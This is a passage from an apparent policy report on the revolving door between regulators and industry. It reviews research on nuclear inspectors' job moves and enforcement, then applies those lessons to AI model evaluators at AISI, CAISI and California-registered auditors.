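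Relaxing the no-return rule would probably do little for that shortage. The rule's main drawback is that it discourages young METI officials from joining the NRA, because they would give up much of their career at METI. METI could lend administrators, and the NRA has few of them between the ages of 30 and 44. But the NRA most needs engineers who can review a reactor design or inspect a plant, and more of those work for power companies and vendors than for METI.

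Under the strategy, the NRA would consider posting experienced recruits to regional offices connected with their previous jobs, while taking care to avoid both cosy relations with the company and excessive interference in its work. A former plant engineer would know where to look and whom to ask, but she would also be inspecting her old colleagues, which American rules are meant to prevent for at least the first year.

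## Statistical studies of regulators' job moves and enforcement

To learn whether job prospects change how regulators behave in general, researchers need to link the careers of many officials to records of what they did in office. Accident inquiries and Inspector General's files are too narrow for this, since an inquiry covers one disaster and a file usually covers one official. For the NRC, two studies each provide half of the evidence needed.

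In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) compared the NRC's inspections of privately run reactors with the political spending of the companies that owned them. In their theory, a company spends money on politics partly to show the regulator that it would fight an unwelcome decision. They found that the biggest spenders complied less with the rules than smaller spenders, yet the NRC monitored them less. This suggests that influence can weaken nuclear enforcement without anyone changing jobs. But the study has no data on regulators' careers, so it cannot show whether inspectors who hoped to work for a company treated it differently.

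*Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies* (Katic, 2015) uses a database compiled by David Nixon of the University of Hawaii. It contains the job histories of 755 people who served on 17 US commissions, including the NRC and the AEC, between 1887 and 2000. When they left, 12% went straight to a company their commission regulated, 19% to a law or consulting firm and 7% to a lobbying firm.

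Katic found that commissioners who had served longer were more likely to join a regulated company, a law firm or a consultancy, which she takes as a sign that employers pay for expertise. Commissioners who left behind more colleagues they had worked with for at least a year were more likely to join law or consulting firms, which suggests that connections matter too. But this second result disappears if the required overlap is 90 days or three years instead of one year. Long service is also an imperfect measure of expertise, because it gives commissioners more chances to do favours as well as more time to learn.

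Even a study with data on both job moves and enforcement would face a selection problem. If it found that inspectors who joined licensees had written fewer violations than inspectors who stayed, one explanation would be that they went easy on licensees to win the jobs. But licensees might prefer to hire people who already sympathise with them, or inspectors who are tired of the work might write fewer violations and leave sooner.

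### Salaries just below the contact ban

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, avoided part of this problem by studying officials who still worked for the government. They used the pay threshold at which the one-year ban on lobbying a former agency starts to apply. Only officials who care about a later job involving such lobbying have a reason to keep their salaries just under the threshold.

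The study's data consist of almost 22 million payroll records for 2004 to 2021. Each person appears once for every year of service, so the data cover fewer than 22 million employees, although accounts of the study often give that figure.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose salaries elsewhere in an agency imply that about 100 people should fall in each $1,000 band near the threshold, but each of the five bands just below it contains 140 people and each of the four just above it contains 50. There are then 200 more people than expected below the threshold and 200 fewer above it, a pattern economists call bunching. The shortfall covers the first $4,000 above the threshold, so that is the most salary anyone gave up to stay under it. Half of the people expected in those four bands are missing, so the estimated share who responded to the ban is 50%.

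Salaries also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as employees waiting at the top of a pay grade. Kalmenovitz and colleagues allowed for those clusters when they calculated how many employees to expect near the threshold. They found significant bunching at 33 of the 166 agencies with enough data. When they repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed significant bunching.

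The SEC provides a better check because its staff were exempt from the one-year ban from 2003 until April 2014. Their salaries showed no significant bunching before the exemption ended and substantial bunching afterwards. Bunching also grew at agencies that had to write new rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an overhaul of financial regulation that made their staff more valuable to industry.

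Employees who bunched had received nearly 30% more promotions over their careers than others whose pay came within $50,000 of the threshold, which suggests that their careers had not stalled. Their promotions and raises slowed as their pay approached the threshold. They were also five percentage points more likely to leave government than similar colleagues, and those who left were more than twice as likely to become lobbyists, though only about 0.2% of all leavers did so.

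The size of the pay cut reveals how much officials value their outside options. In the simplest version of the model, the fraction of her pay that an official will give up to avoid the ban is:

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is how attractive private work is compared with government work, and τ is the fraction of her private earnings she would lose to the ban. The discount rate r measures how much less she values future money, and μ is her yearly pay growth. With λ at 10%, θ at 1, τ at 4%, r at 10% and μ at 4%, she would give up about 6.7% of her pay. If private work were twice as attractive, she would give up twice as much. Someone whose skills were worthless outside government would give up nothing, and there would be no bunching.

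### What the 49% and the 7.4% measure

According to the abstract, 49% of regulators at the 33 agencies respond to the prospect of outside jobs, and they give up 7.4% of their potential wages. Both figures need careful interpretation.

The 49% is an average of shares calculated as in the example above. It describes only people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues treat it as a guide to the whole workforce. That may be right, but only if junior staff think like senior ones. Only 4.3% of the employees they could follow at these agencies ever earned just below the threshold, within $5,000 of it.

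The estimates for individual agencies are also imprecise. Kalmenovitz and colleagues show 15 agencies in detail, and only three have an estimated share more than twice its standard error. For those three, the estimate is 100%. The tax agency supplies nearly half of the payroll records in the group, so the average depends heavily on its employees.

The 7.4% figure is a pay cut of $6,388 as a share of the average salary at the agency. An official at the threshold earned far more than the average, about $185,000 in 2022 dollars, so the cut was roughly 3.5% of their pay. The $6,388 is also the cut accepted by the official who was only just willing to bunch, and others who bunched gave up less.

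The basic finding still holds. Many officials near the threshold held down their pay to keep a later job open before they had a particular employer in mind, a stage at which US recusal rules do not apply. But the method detects only people who value being able to lobby their old agency. An engineer who expects to work behind the scenes has little reason to hold down her salary, even if she thinks about an industry job every day.

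### From salaries to enforcement

To test whether the motive shown by bunching affects officials' conduct, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the threshold with those paid up to $5,000 below it. Before 2014 the ban applied to neither group, and the two brought cases at similar rates. From 2014 it applied only to the better-paid group. If officials are lenient toward industry to win jobs, the better-paid group should have become relatively stricter, because its members had less to gain from leniency. If instead officials are strict to show their skill, the group should have become relatively more lenient.

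It became relatively stricter. The most detailed comparison was between lawyers in the same office and year. Those above the threshold became about 35 percentage points more likely than those below it to bring any enforcement action in a given year. The difference was concentrated in contested cases and cases alleging fraud, with little change in settlements.

This study is the basis for the claim that the revolving door leads to fewer enforcement actions, and it is good evidence for leniency in hope of a job. However, the abstract's wording is broader than the result. The study covers about 600 lawyers at one financial regulator. In the simplest comparison, the likelihood of bringing a case hardly changed for lawyers above the threshold but fell by 40 percentage points for those below it. The conclusion that the ban made the lawyers above the threshold stricter holds only if both groups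 would have declined together without it.

The membership of the groups also changed, with lawyers below the threshold rising from 64% of the sample before the ban to 94% after it. The few who stayed above it while their colleagues moved below may have been those who planned to spend their careers at the SEC and would have worked hard on difficult cases anyway. Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for each lawyer's length of service and for the larger number of lawyers sharing the cases below the threshold, but not for the lawyers' private career plans.

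Their other evidence on regulation is weaker. They found that agencies with bunching had 15% fewer rules in force than other agencies, and that companies spent fewer hours complying with those rules. The comparison has no controls, even though it sets agencies such as the Farm Credit Administration against ones such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which do nearly everything differently.

Their model also predicts that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, mainly because officials could still avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7%. A university summary of the research, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, gives the second figure as almost 3%, so the estimate seems to depend on the version of the model.

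Doubling an official's disincentive to be lenient, for example through closer monitoring, would cut leniency by 50% in the model but also reduce the supply of recruits by 4%. The 50% figure follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the disincentive rises with the square of leniency, so doubling it roughly halves the leniency an official chooses. The comparison is still useful because it highlights that a ban applies to some officials while supervision applies to all of them, but it doesn't show that supervision would work that well at a real agency.

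### Whether the figures apply to the NRC

Kalmenovitz and colleagues give examples of agencies with and without bunching, but the NRC is not among them, so the 49% figure is not a sound estimate for nuclear regulators.

The study offers mixed hints about the NRC. Agencies with bunching were more likely than others to be led by a board or commission (36% against 21%), as the NRC is, and to have the power to bring their own lawsuits. But most of the examples with bunching regulate finance or handle money. The federal bodies whose technical work is closest to the NRC's, including the Federal Aviation Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, showed no bunching.

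The threshold is also too high to be useful for studying nuclear inspectors. It is at least $23,000 above the top basic pay on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. At the NRC, the one-year ban mostly affects presidential appointees and senior executives, and an ordinary resident inspector doesn't have to turn down a raise to avoid it. A study that found no bunching of NRC salaries below the threshold would therefore reveal little about whether inspectors hope to work in the industry.

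### Officials who later changed jobs

Most other researchers start with officials who left and look back at what they did in office. Their results conflict.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) reported that patent examiners were more lenient toward the companies they later joined. By contrast, work by deHaan and colleagues (2015) suggests that private employers hired SEC lawyers who had been strict. Kalmenovitz and colleagues object that, in both cases, the officials' conduct may have attracted job offers even if the officials did not intend it to. An examiner might approve a company's applications because she admires its research, and later join it for the same reason.

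The type of employer might explain some of the difference. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants to hire someone who knows how to build a case, and it loses nothing if she once built a strong one against another firm's client. A company that applies for patents benefits directly when the examiner grants them.

Researchers disagree about what two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, Gormley (1979) and Cohen (1986), show. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite them as evidence of no bias toward industry, while Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, cites them as evidence of capture. Charles-Cadogan repeats a figure from a review of the field that may help to explain the disagreement: communications commissioners who took industry jobs increased their support for industry by nearly 11% in their last year in office.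 These commissioners could have shown no unusual bias for most of their terms.

Katic tracked moves between seed companies and the US Department of Agriculture from 1995 to 2010 and measured how quickly the department approved each company's genetically modified crops. Companies with ties to a regulator got faster approvals while that person was in office, but the advantage disappeared once the regulator had moved to the company. If companies had gained mainly from the regulator's knowledge of the process, approvals should have become faster after the move, when the companies could use that knowledge.

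Katic also found that companies with worse records were more likely to form these ties, which makes it harder to attribute the advantage to good companies attracting good people. But faster approvals are not necessarily careless, and she did not measure whether the approved crops caused problems.

*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on the opposite side. It traced the careers of senior federal regulators since college. Those who moved between government and business did more regulating, enforced more strictly and handled more complex rules than those who did not. This fits the idea that officials show off their skill, and the complexity also fits Brezis's suggestion that they create rules only they understand. The findings could equally mean that energetic people both regulate a lot and receive more job offers.

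Joseph Kalmenovitz worked on both this study and the payroll study. The two reached opposite conclusions, but they looked at different people. Many of the most senior regulators already earn too much to avoid the one-year ban, and their reputations depend on large public decisions. A lawyer in the middle of an agency can drop a case without anyone outside noticing. Job prospects might therefore make leaders more active and their staff more lenient, although no one has tested this directly.

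### Laws that restrict later jobs

Another approach is to compare officials who face a restriction with officials who do not, as Law and Long did for US state utility commissioners. Besides the loss of expertise already described, they found that revolving-door laws temporarily lowered electricity prices for industrial customers but did not affect prices for shops or households, according to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the laws made commissioners stricter, because households should probably have benefited too if commissioners had stopped favouring utilities.

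A state might pass one of these laws after a scandal, when its commissioners would be under pressure to hold down prices anyway, so lower prices may not be an effect of the law. Price is also a poor measure of safety, because a commissioner can please customers by refusing to let a utility charge them for maintenance.

Restrictions can also redirect hiring. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, Cain and Drutman (2014) found that after Congress imposed a one-year ban on some of its former staff in 2007, fewer of them became lobbyists, but demand rose for staff the ban did not cover. A nuclear vendor that could not use a former NRC executive to lobby the agency might instead hire a branch chief who had worked under that executive.

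### What the hiring companies gained

Some researchers study whether employers benefit from hiring former officials, rather than how those officials acted in office. Incerti collected data on the first job after retirement of every Japanese civil servant who reported one from 2009 to 2019. About 6,100 joined companies, and about 6,300 went to public corporations or non-profit bodies, many of which depended on government money.

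Incerti matched each company that hired an official with similar companies that did not, using measures such as size and earnings, and compared their government loans before and after the appointment. Companies that hired senior officials from the powerful economic ministries went on to receive more in loans, and investors reacted well to the appointments. The matching accounts for differences in these measures, but a company that plans to ask for a loan may hire an official to help get it, and one finance expert told Incerti that banks hired more officials when they were in trouble.

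These results support the view that companies pay for access. Incerti's interviewees, who included officials and executives, often thought retired officials lacked technical or managerial skill. That may be peculiar to Japan, where ministries mostly employ generalists. The results do not settle the argument about amakudari and Fukushima, because they concern loans rather than inspections. In Incerti's data, the electric power industry also hired mainly from the infrastructure ministry, not from METI, which had supervised nuclear safety until 2012.

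US companies also seem to gain from hiring former officials. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies and found that more than half of the companies employed someone who had worked for a federal executive agency. A company was more likely to win federal contracts after appointing an official who had left government within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio consider this consistent with companies hiring such officials for their knowledge. But according to Charles-Cadogan, some of the contracts were later renegotiated at higher prices.

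### Regulators who came from industry

There is much less evidence on moves from industry into regulators. Charles-Cadogan summarises a study by Colonnello and colleagues (2023) of former finance executives on the boards of European bank supervisors. Before the European Union centralised supervision of its largest banks, the executives' presence was associated with higher bank valuations, faster growth and less capital to absorb losses. Katic also found better results for seed companies whose former employees were regulating them.

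Both findings could be explained by regulators sharing the industry's outlook or being loyal to a former employer. The bank result could also reflect government policy, since a government that wants its banks to grow may appoint supervisors from the industry and relax the rules at the same time. These explanations would be hard to separate at the NRC too, because President Trump appointed commissioners from industry while directing the agency to approve reactors faster.

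| Study | Move | Main protection against selection | Prediction it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalmenovitz and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Exit, before any job offer | Compares lawyers just above and below a pay threshold, before and after a ban | Leniency to win a job |
| deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Exit | Limited; strictness may have attracted the offers | Strictness to show skill |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | Exit | Limited; examiners may join companies they already favour | Leniency to win a job |
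| Katic, seed approvals | Both | Compares the periods before and after the move | Leniency before an exit move |
| Duchin and colleagues, senior regulators | Both | Compares people who moved with people who did not | Strictness to show skill |
| Law and Long, utility commissioners | Exit | Compares states with and without restrictions | Weak support for leniency |
| Incerti, Japanese companies | Exit | Matches companies that hired with similar ones that did not | None directly; suggests access has value |
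| Colonnello and colleagues, bank supervisors | Entry | Limited; policy may change with appointments | Shared outlook or old loyalty |

The study that best guards against selection bias supports the view that the revolving door makes regulators more lenient. This is stronger evidence than a count of the studies on each side, but it is one result from one agency.

### How far the results carry over to nuclear regulation

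*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes an article arguing that researchers have been wrong to treat the revolving door as a single practice. The nuclear revolving door differs from those economists have studied in several ways that affect what to expect from it.

A nuclear inspector's likely next employer is often the company she inspects or another that runs the same kind of plant. This makes her more like a patent examiner than an SEC lawyer who joins a law firm that defends companies, and it makes leniency more likely. But a licensee has good reasons to want someone who can find faults before they cause a shutdown or an accident, whereas a patent applicant has less use for an examiner who finds reasons to refuse.

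The small number of employers could also make leniency harder to detect. An inspector who annoyed one utility might worry about her reputation at all of them, since their executives know one another. Merrifield's reference from the head of Exelon is an example of such contacts. The inspector might then be softer toward every licensee, and a study comparing her treatment of her future employer with her treatment of other companies would find no difference.

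Katic's results on commissioners leave the value of nuclear expertise uncertain, because the NRC probably belongs to two groups with different results. Longer service helped commissioners get jobs with regulated companies, law firms or consultancies when their commission dealt with a single industry, as the NRC does. It had no clear effect at commissions that mainly wrote social regulation, a category that usually includes safety.

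The harm is even harder to measure because reactor accidents are too rare for researchers to count them the way they count lawsuits, patents or loans. An inspector could be too lenient for twenty years without an accident, and a pump could fail while an inspector who did everything right was working at the plant. Violations are far more common, but the number an inspector reports also depends on how well the plant is run.

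### A study that NRC records would allow

The NRC already has much of the information needed for a better test. Its public inspection reports name the inspectors and describe each violation, and it grades findings at reactors by their importance to safety. It has used broadly the same inspection system since 2000. Payroll records could show when each inspector joined and left, but not where they went next. For that, researchers would need professional profiles, company announcements or, preferably, a confidential survey of former staff.

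The researchers should count the faults an inspector missed as well as those she reported. When a later inspector or the licensee discovers a fault, the records sometimes show how long it had existed. A fault that had been visible for three years counts against everyone who inspected that equipment during that time. Inspectors from other sites could provide a further check, because they have no daily connection with the plants they visit.

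Four comparisons would then help to separate the explanations.

- **The same plant under successive inspectors.** The equipment and management stay roughly the same, so a sudden change in findings probably comes from the inspector.
- **The last year before leaving for a licensee, compared with the last year before retiring or joining another agency.** People may work less hard before any departure. Only a larger drop among those going to industry would suggest leniency to win a job, and a rise would suggest that they were showing their skill.
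- **Recruits from licensees, compared with recruits from the navy or universities.** The comparison should leave out the recruits' former employers, because recusal already keeps them away from those companies for a time. If former utility staff missed more faults elsewhere, that would point to a shared outlook. If they missed fewer, it would support hiring them.
- **Inspectors on either side of the change in the site limit.** Someone who reached seven years at a plant in the summer of 2025 normally had to move, while someone who reached seven years that winter could stay. If long service among plant staff makes inspectors lenient, those who stayed should gradually miss more than their replacements at similar plants.

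The comparison of recruits matters most for current policy, because the NRC is short of experienced staff.

The main obstacle would be the small number of moves. Suppose 60 resident inspectors had left for licensees since 2000, and each would normally have reported four findings in their final year, for a total of 240. Chance alone would often move that total up or down by about 15, so a 10% drop, or 24 findings, would be hard to distinguish from chance. A 15% drop would be easier to detect. If only one finding in 50 was serious, there would be about five serious findings, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

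Supervisors also review findings before the NRC publishes them, so the final reports may hide leniency by an inspector or her manager. Drafts would show who removed or downgraded a violation. Outside researchers would probably struggle to get the drafts, but the Inspector General could examine them and publish the results without naming anyone.

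## AI evaluators who come from or return to AI developers

Governments and private organisations have begun to test AI models for dangers such as helping users attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The AI evaluators who run these tests have much the same problem as nuclear inspectors. The companies whose models they test hold much of the knowledge they need and are likely to want to hire them.

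Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff, who came from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines unreleased models and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. By October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI, and the new name includes "Super Intelligence". The European Union has an AI Office, and private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research.

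### Moves in 2026

The table below covers five appointments and departures in 2026. In each, someone either joined a body that tests a leading AI developer's models after working for that developer, or left such a body for a developer.

| Person | From | To | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI | Director of CAISI | Yes, entry |
| Chris Fall | Former Energy Department official | Director of CAISI | No |
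| Arvind Raman | Commerce Department, earlier Purdue University | Acting director of CAISI | No |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a UK agency that funds research | Anthropic | No, ARIA is not an evaluator |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of AISI | Vice-chair of AISI, with a part-time post at Stanford's Hoover Institution | No |

Only Burns's appointment counts as a move, and it lasted days. The real number of moves is almost certainly higher, because the table includes only people senior enough to make the news, not ordinary testers. It also leaves out moves before 2026 and the staff of the EU AI Office, METR and Apollo Research. Including AISI's recruits from technology companies could change the count greatly.

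Accounts of Burns's departure differ. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that he was still onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, he left less than a week after taking office, and reports at the time suggested the administration had forced him out because he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with.

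If those reports are right, the administration's objection to Burns's move from industry into government was unusual. Critics of the revolving door usually worry that a recruit will be lenient toward a whole industry, but the administration's quarrel was with one company. Burns could have recused himself from work on Anthropic's models and still overseen tests of other companies' models, though he would then have missed some of CAISI's most important work.

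Fall, the director chosen from government, resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

There is more public information about officials who dealt with AI policy or research funding. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA and left that post days later. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that Members of Parliament wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict of interest.

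Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". He now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. Britain's appointments watchdog banned both men from lobbying the government for two years, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*.

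City AM argues that technology companies also pay former officials for their understanding of how governments think, which officials can share even under a lobbying ban. An evaluator could similarly offer knowledge of which tests the government runs, which a developer could use to make a model safer or merely to help it pass.

### Limits on government evaluators

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so its permanent staff are presumably civil servants covered by Britain's Business Appointment Rules. An evaluator at the institute who has tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and wants to join one of them probably has commercially sensitive information about the other. She would therefore have to ask permission, and her department could delay the move or keep her off certain projects.

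On paper, Britain restricts its AI evaluators more than its nuclear inspectors, whom the Rules do not automatically cover. It is harder to know how strictly departments apply the Rules to junior staff, because the Civil Service Commission has promised to publish only its advice on senior officials.

People at AISI can also hold posts at other organisations at the same time. Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She kept an advisory role in government alongside her new posts at AISI and Stanford. If an official held a post at an AI developer in the same way, a cooling-off period could not address the conflict of interest, because the official would never have left government. Clifford had this kind of conflict when his roles at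 ARIA and Anthropic briefly overlapped.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its employees are under the same general federal rules as NRC staff. An evaluator who left for a developer could start work immediately, subject to the usual bans on contacting the government on the developer's behalf.

The lifetime ban will probably matter much less in AI than in nuclear power, because cases are shorter. A reactor application can take years, while AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. An American evaluator who had done a similar test could leave CAISI and, a few months later, argue for the company's next model, unless the government considered the two models part of the same case. The one-year ban would stop her only if she had been senior enough.

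The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose staff rules are closer to Britain's. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, officials must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job if it is related to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's interests.

None of these rules protects evaluators from political pressure. The White House recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people think closer ties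 could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics fear they could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, which makes leniency harder to detect, whatever the cause. The NRC's inspection reports are public, so researchers could use them to study how inspectors acted before changing jobs. To study CAISI's evaluators in the same way, they would need access to private records.

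### California's rules for private auditors

Civil service rules do not bind private evaluators, so most limits on them come from their contracts and their organisations' own policies. In September 2026 California enacted two laws that will add legal duties for some private evaluators.

One of the laws, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The other law, SB 813, defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon might fall outside that definition if no state law required the company to control the risk.

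A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must also refuse an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these standards, presumably because their profession has its own standards.

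An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill also lists a ban on any financial interest in the audited company beyond what the audit required. The summary of the enacted law includes neither 12-month limit.

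Suppose an auditor finishes her work at a developer on 30 June. The earlier version would have barred her from joining the company until the following summer, but the enacted version, as summarised, would let her apply on 1 July. If she could see how the company had treated earlier auditors, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the prospect of a job could influence her even if the company never discussed one during the audit.

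The effect of the change is less clear for auditors who come from a developer. The fixed limit would have ended after a year, even for an auditor who had once led the team she was now auditing. The new standard could still exclude her, but it could also admit someone who left the company six months ago and believes she can be fair. The auditor makes the first judgement about her own fairness, and the state may not hear about a bad judgement unless somebody complains.

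SB 813 deals with organisations rather than individuals. It lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations", but no developer has to hire one. By 1 January 2028 the state must write criteria for choosing these organisations that cover how they manage conflicts of interest. A designated organisation must report relevant changes in its funding each year and can lose its designation over a conflict of interest.

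The law's full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no cooling-off period. The state could still add one to its criteria, but the law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a great deal about the systems that verifiers assess, though their employers may want to hire verifiers' staff and have little reason to support a long ban on such hiring.

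The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework and notes that the governor's expert panel had recommended independent evaluations. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state AI safety commission and made clear that hiring a verifier was optional. BSA still considered a state framework premature.

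BSA's objection has some basis. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. But without agreed methods, it is also hard to prove that an auditor was too lenient, which makes limits on conflicts of interest more useful.

### Money and access

Under SB 813, a developer may pay its verifier reasonable market rates but may not make any payment depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from each of five developers. If one leaves after a harsh finding, the verifier loses a fifth of its income, and a reputation for harshness could drive away others. Its staff might therefore be lenient to protect their present jobs, even if none of them wants to work for a developer.

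American nuclear licensees also pay fees for their own regulation, but they cannot switch regulators. AI developers who use a verifier also have a legal reason to want an audit. Under SB 813, the fact that a company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees parts of the US financial sector. If every developer had to be evaluated by the same body, none could choose a more lenient evaluator. But an industry-led body would probably recruit heavily from the industry, so evaluators sharing the developers' outlook could become a bigger problem.

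Publicly funded evaluators do not depend on fees from developers. Britain has put £360 million into AISI. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But both bodies still need developers to let them test unreleased models.

AISI's experience in 2026 suggests that access to models can change quickly. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let it test their new models. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Nuclear licensees, by contrast, cannot refuse NRC inspections.

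An evaluator who relies on a company's goodwill could soften a report to preserve that goodwill, and limits on later jobs would not prevent this. AISI's published work offers some evidence against this concern. AISI reported major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and one of its teams bypassed the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the companies so they can try to fix the problems, which gives developers a reason to welcome skilled testers, though they may still prefer that testers not discuss the results publicly.

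### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

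Embedded evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. An evaluator who works inside a developer could learn how its staff train a model and what they do when a test goes badly, which is hard to learn from the finished model. But she would also spend her days with people who do similar work, probably for more money, and who might suggest that she join them. If her work counted as a covered audit, California's ban on job talks would last as long as her posting, so it could restrict her more than it would restrict an auditor who visits for a month.

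The NRC has inspectors work at other sites and limits how many years they can spend at one plant. These remedies would be hard to copy for AI evaluators because there are few leading AI developers and they compete with one another, so a company might refuse to admit someone who had just spent a year inside a rival. The evaluator's own organisation could instead bring her back regularly to test models from outside the company, and send a colleague to check her work.

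A more serious difference is the company's power over the evaluator. A plant manager can complain to the NRC about a resident inspector, but he cannot remove the NRC from the plant. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit outside evaluators' access or forgo their evaluations altogether. An embedded evaluator might therefore have to consider whether a harsh report would end her whole team's posting. A contract would reduce that pressure if it set a fixed term, guaranteed a right to publish and barred the developer from choosing her replacement.

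Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if developers also set up or hire their own. One possible mission for a government body is to check the private evaluators' work, as NRC managers check their inspectors. It would need staff who understand the work, and many of the candidates would again come from developers or private evaluators.

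### How nuclear practice compares

| Measure | Nuclear practice | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | One year from a former employer's cases for US recruits | The same for CAISI staff; an open-ended standard for registered auditors in California |
| Contact bans | One year, two years or life in the United States, depending on rank and case | The same for CAISI staff; two years for the most senior UK civil servants |
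| Employment bans | One year in Canada and three in France and South Korea, for some officials and companies | Possible delay of up to two years for AISI staff; job talks banned only during the audit in California |
| Share ownership | Forbidden to certain NRC staff for companies on a published list | Recusal for CAISI staff with a financial stake; in California, no audit if the stake would impair independence |
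| Inspectors on site | NRC employees, with a ten-year limit at one plant and some exceptions | Voluntary commitments by developers, which can limit access |

The rules for government staff look fairly similar in the nuclear and AI industries, but differences between the industries change how well the rules work. For example, if a recruit from Anthropic joined CAISI and each of the five developers it works with supplied an equal share of its tests, she would have to recuse herself from a fifth of the work. CAISI could manage that with one recruit, but if half the team came from the same company, it might struggle to test that company's models at all.

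A recruit who is recused from testing her former employer's models can still test its rivals' models and might be too harsh on them, a conflict that received less attention in nuclear power. If she had kept shares in her old company, she would have a financial reason to be harsh, because a damaging report on a competitor could raise the value of those shares. Section 208 might not bar a federal evaluator from such a test, because it may be hard to show that the test would predictably affect her shares.

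Shares are an important part of the problem because developers use them to pay researchers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was not an evaluator, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He left two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). An evaluator who had stayed at a developer until her shares vested could start her new job with a large personal interest in the developer's success.

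An NRC-style ban on ownership would remove that interest, but shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, and the 90 days the NRC normally allows might be too short for some recruits. An AI evaluator could instead keep the shares and stay out of all work that might affect them, but with so few developers, that could rule out most of the job.

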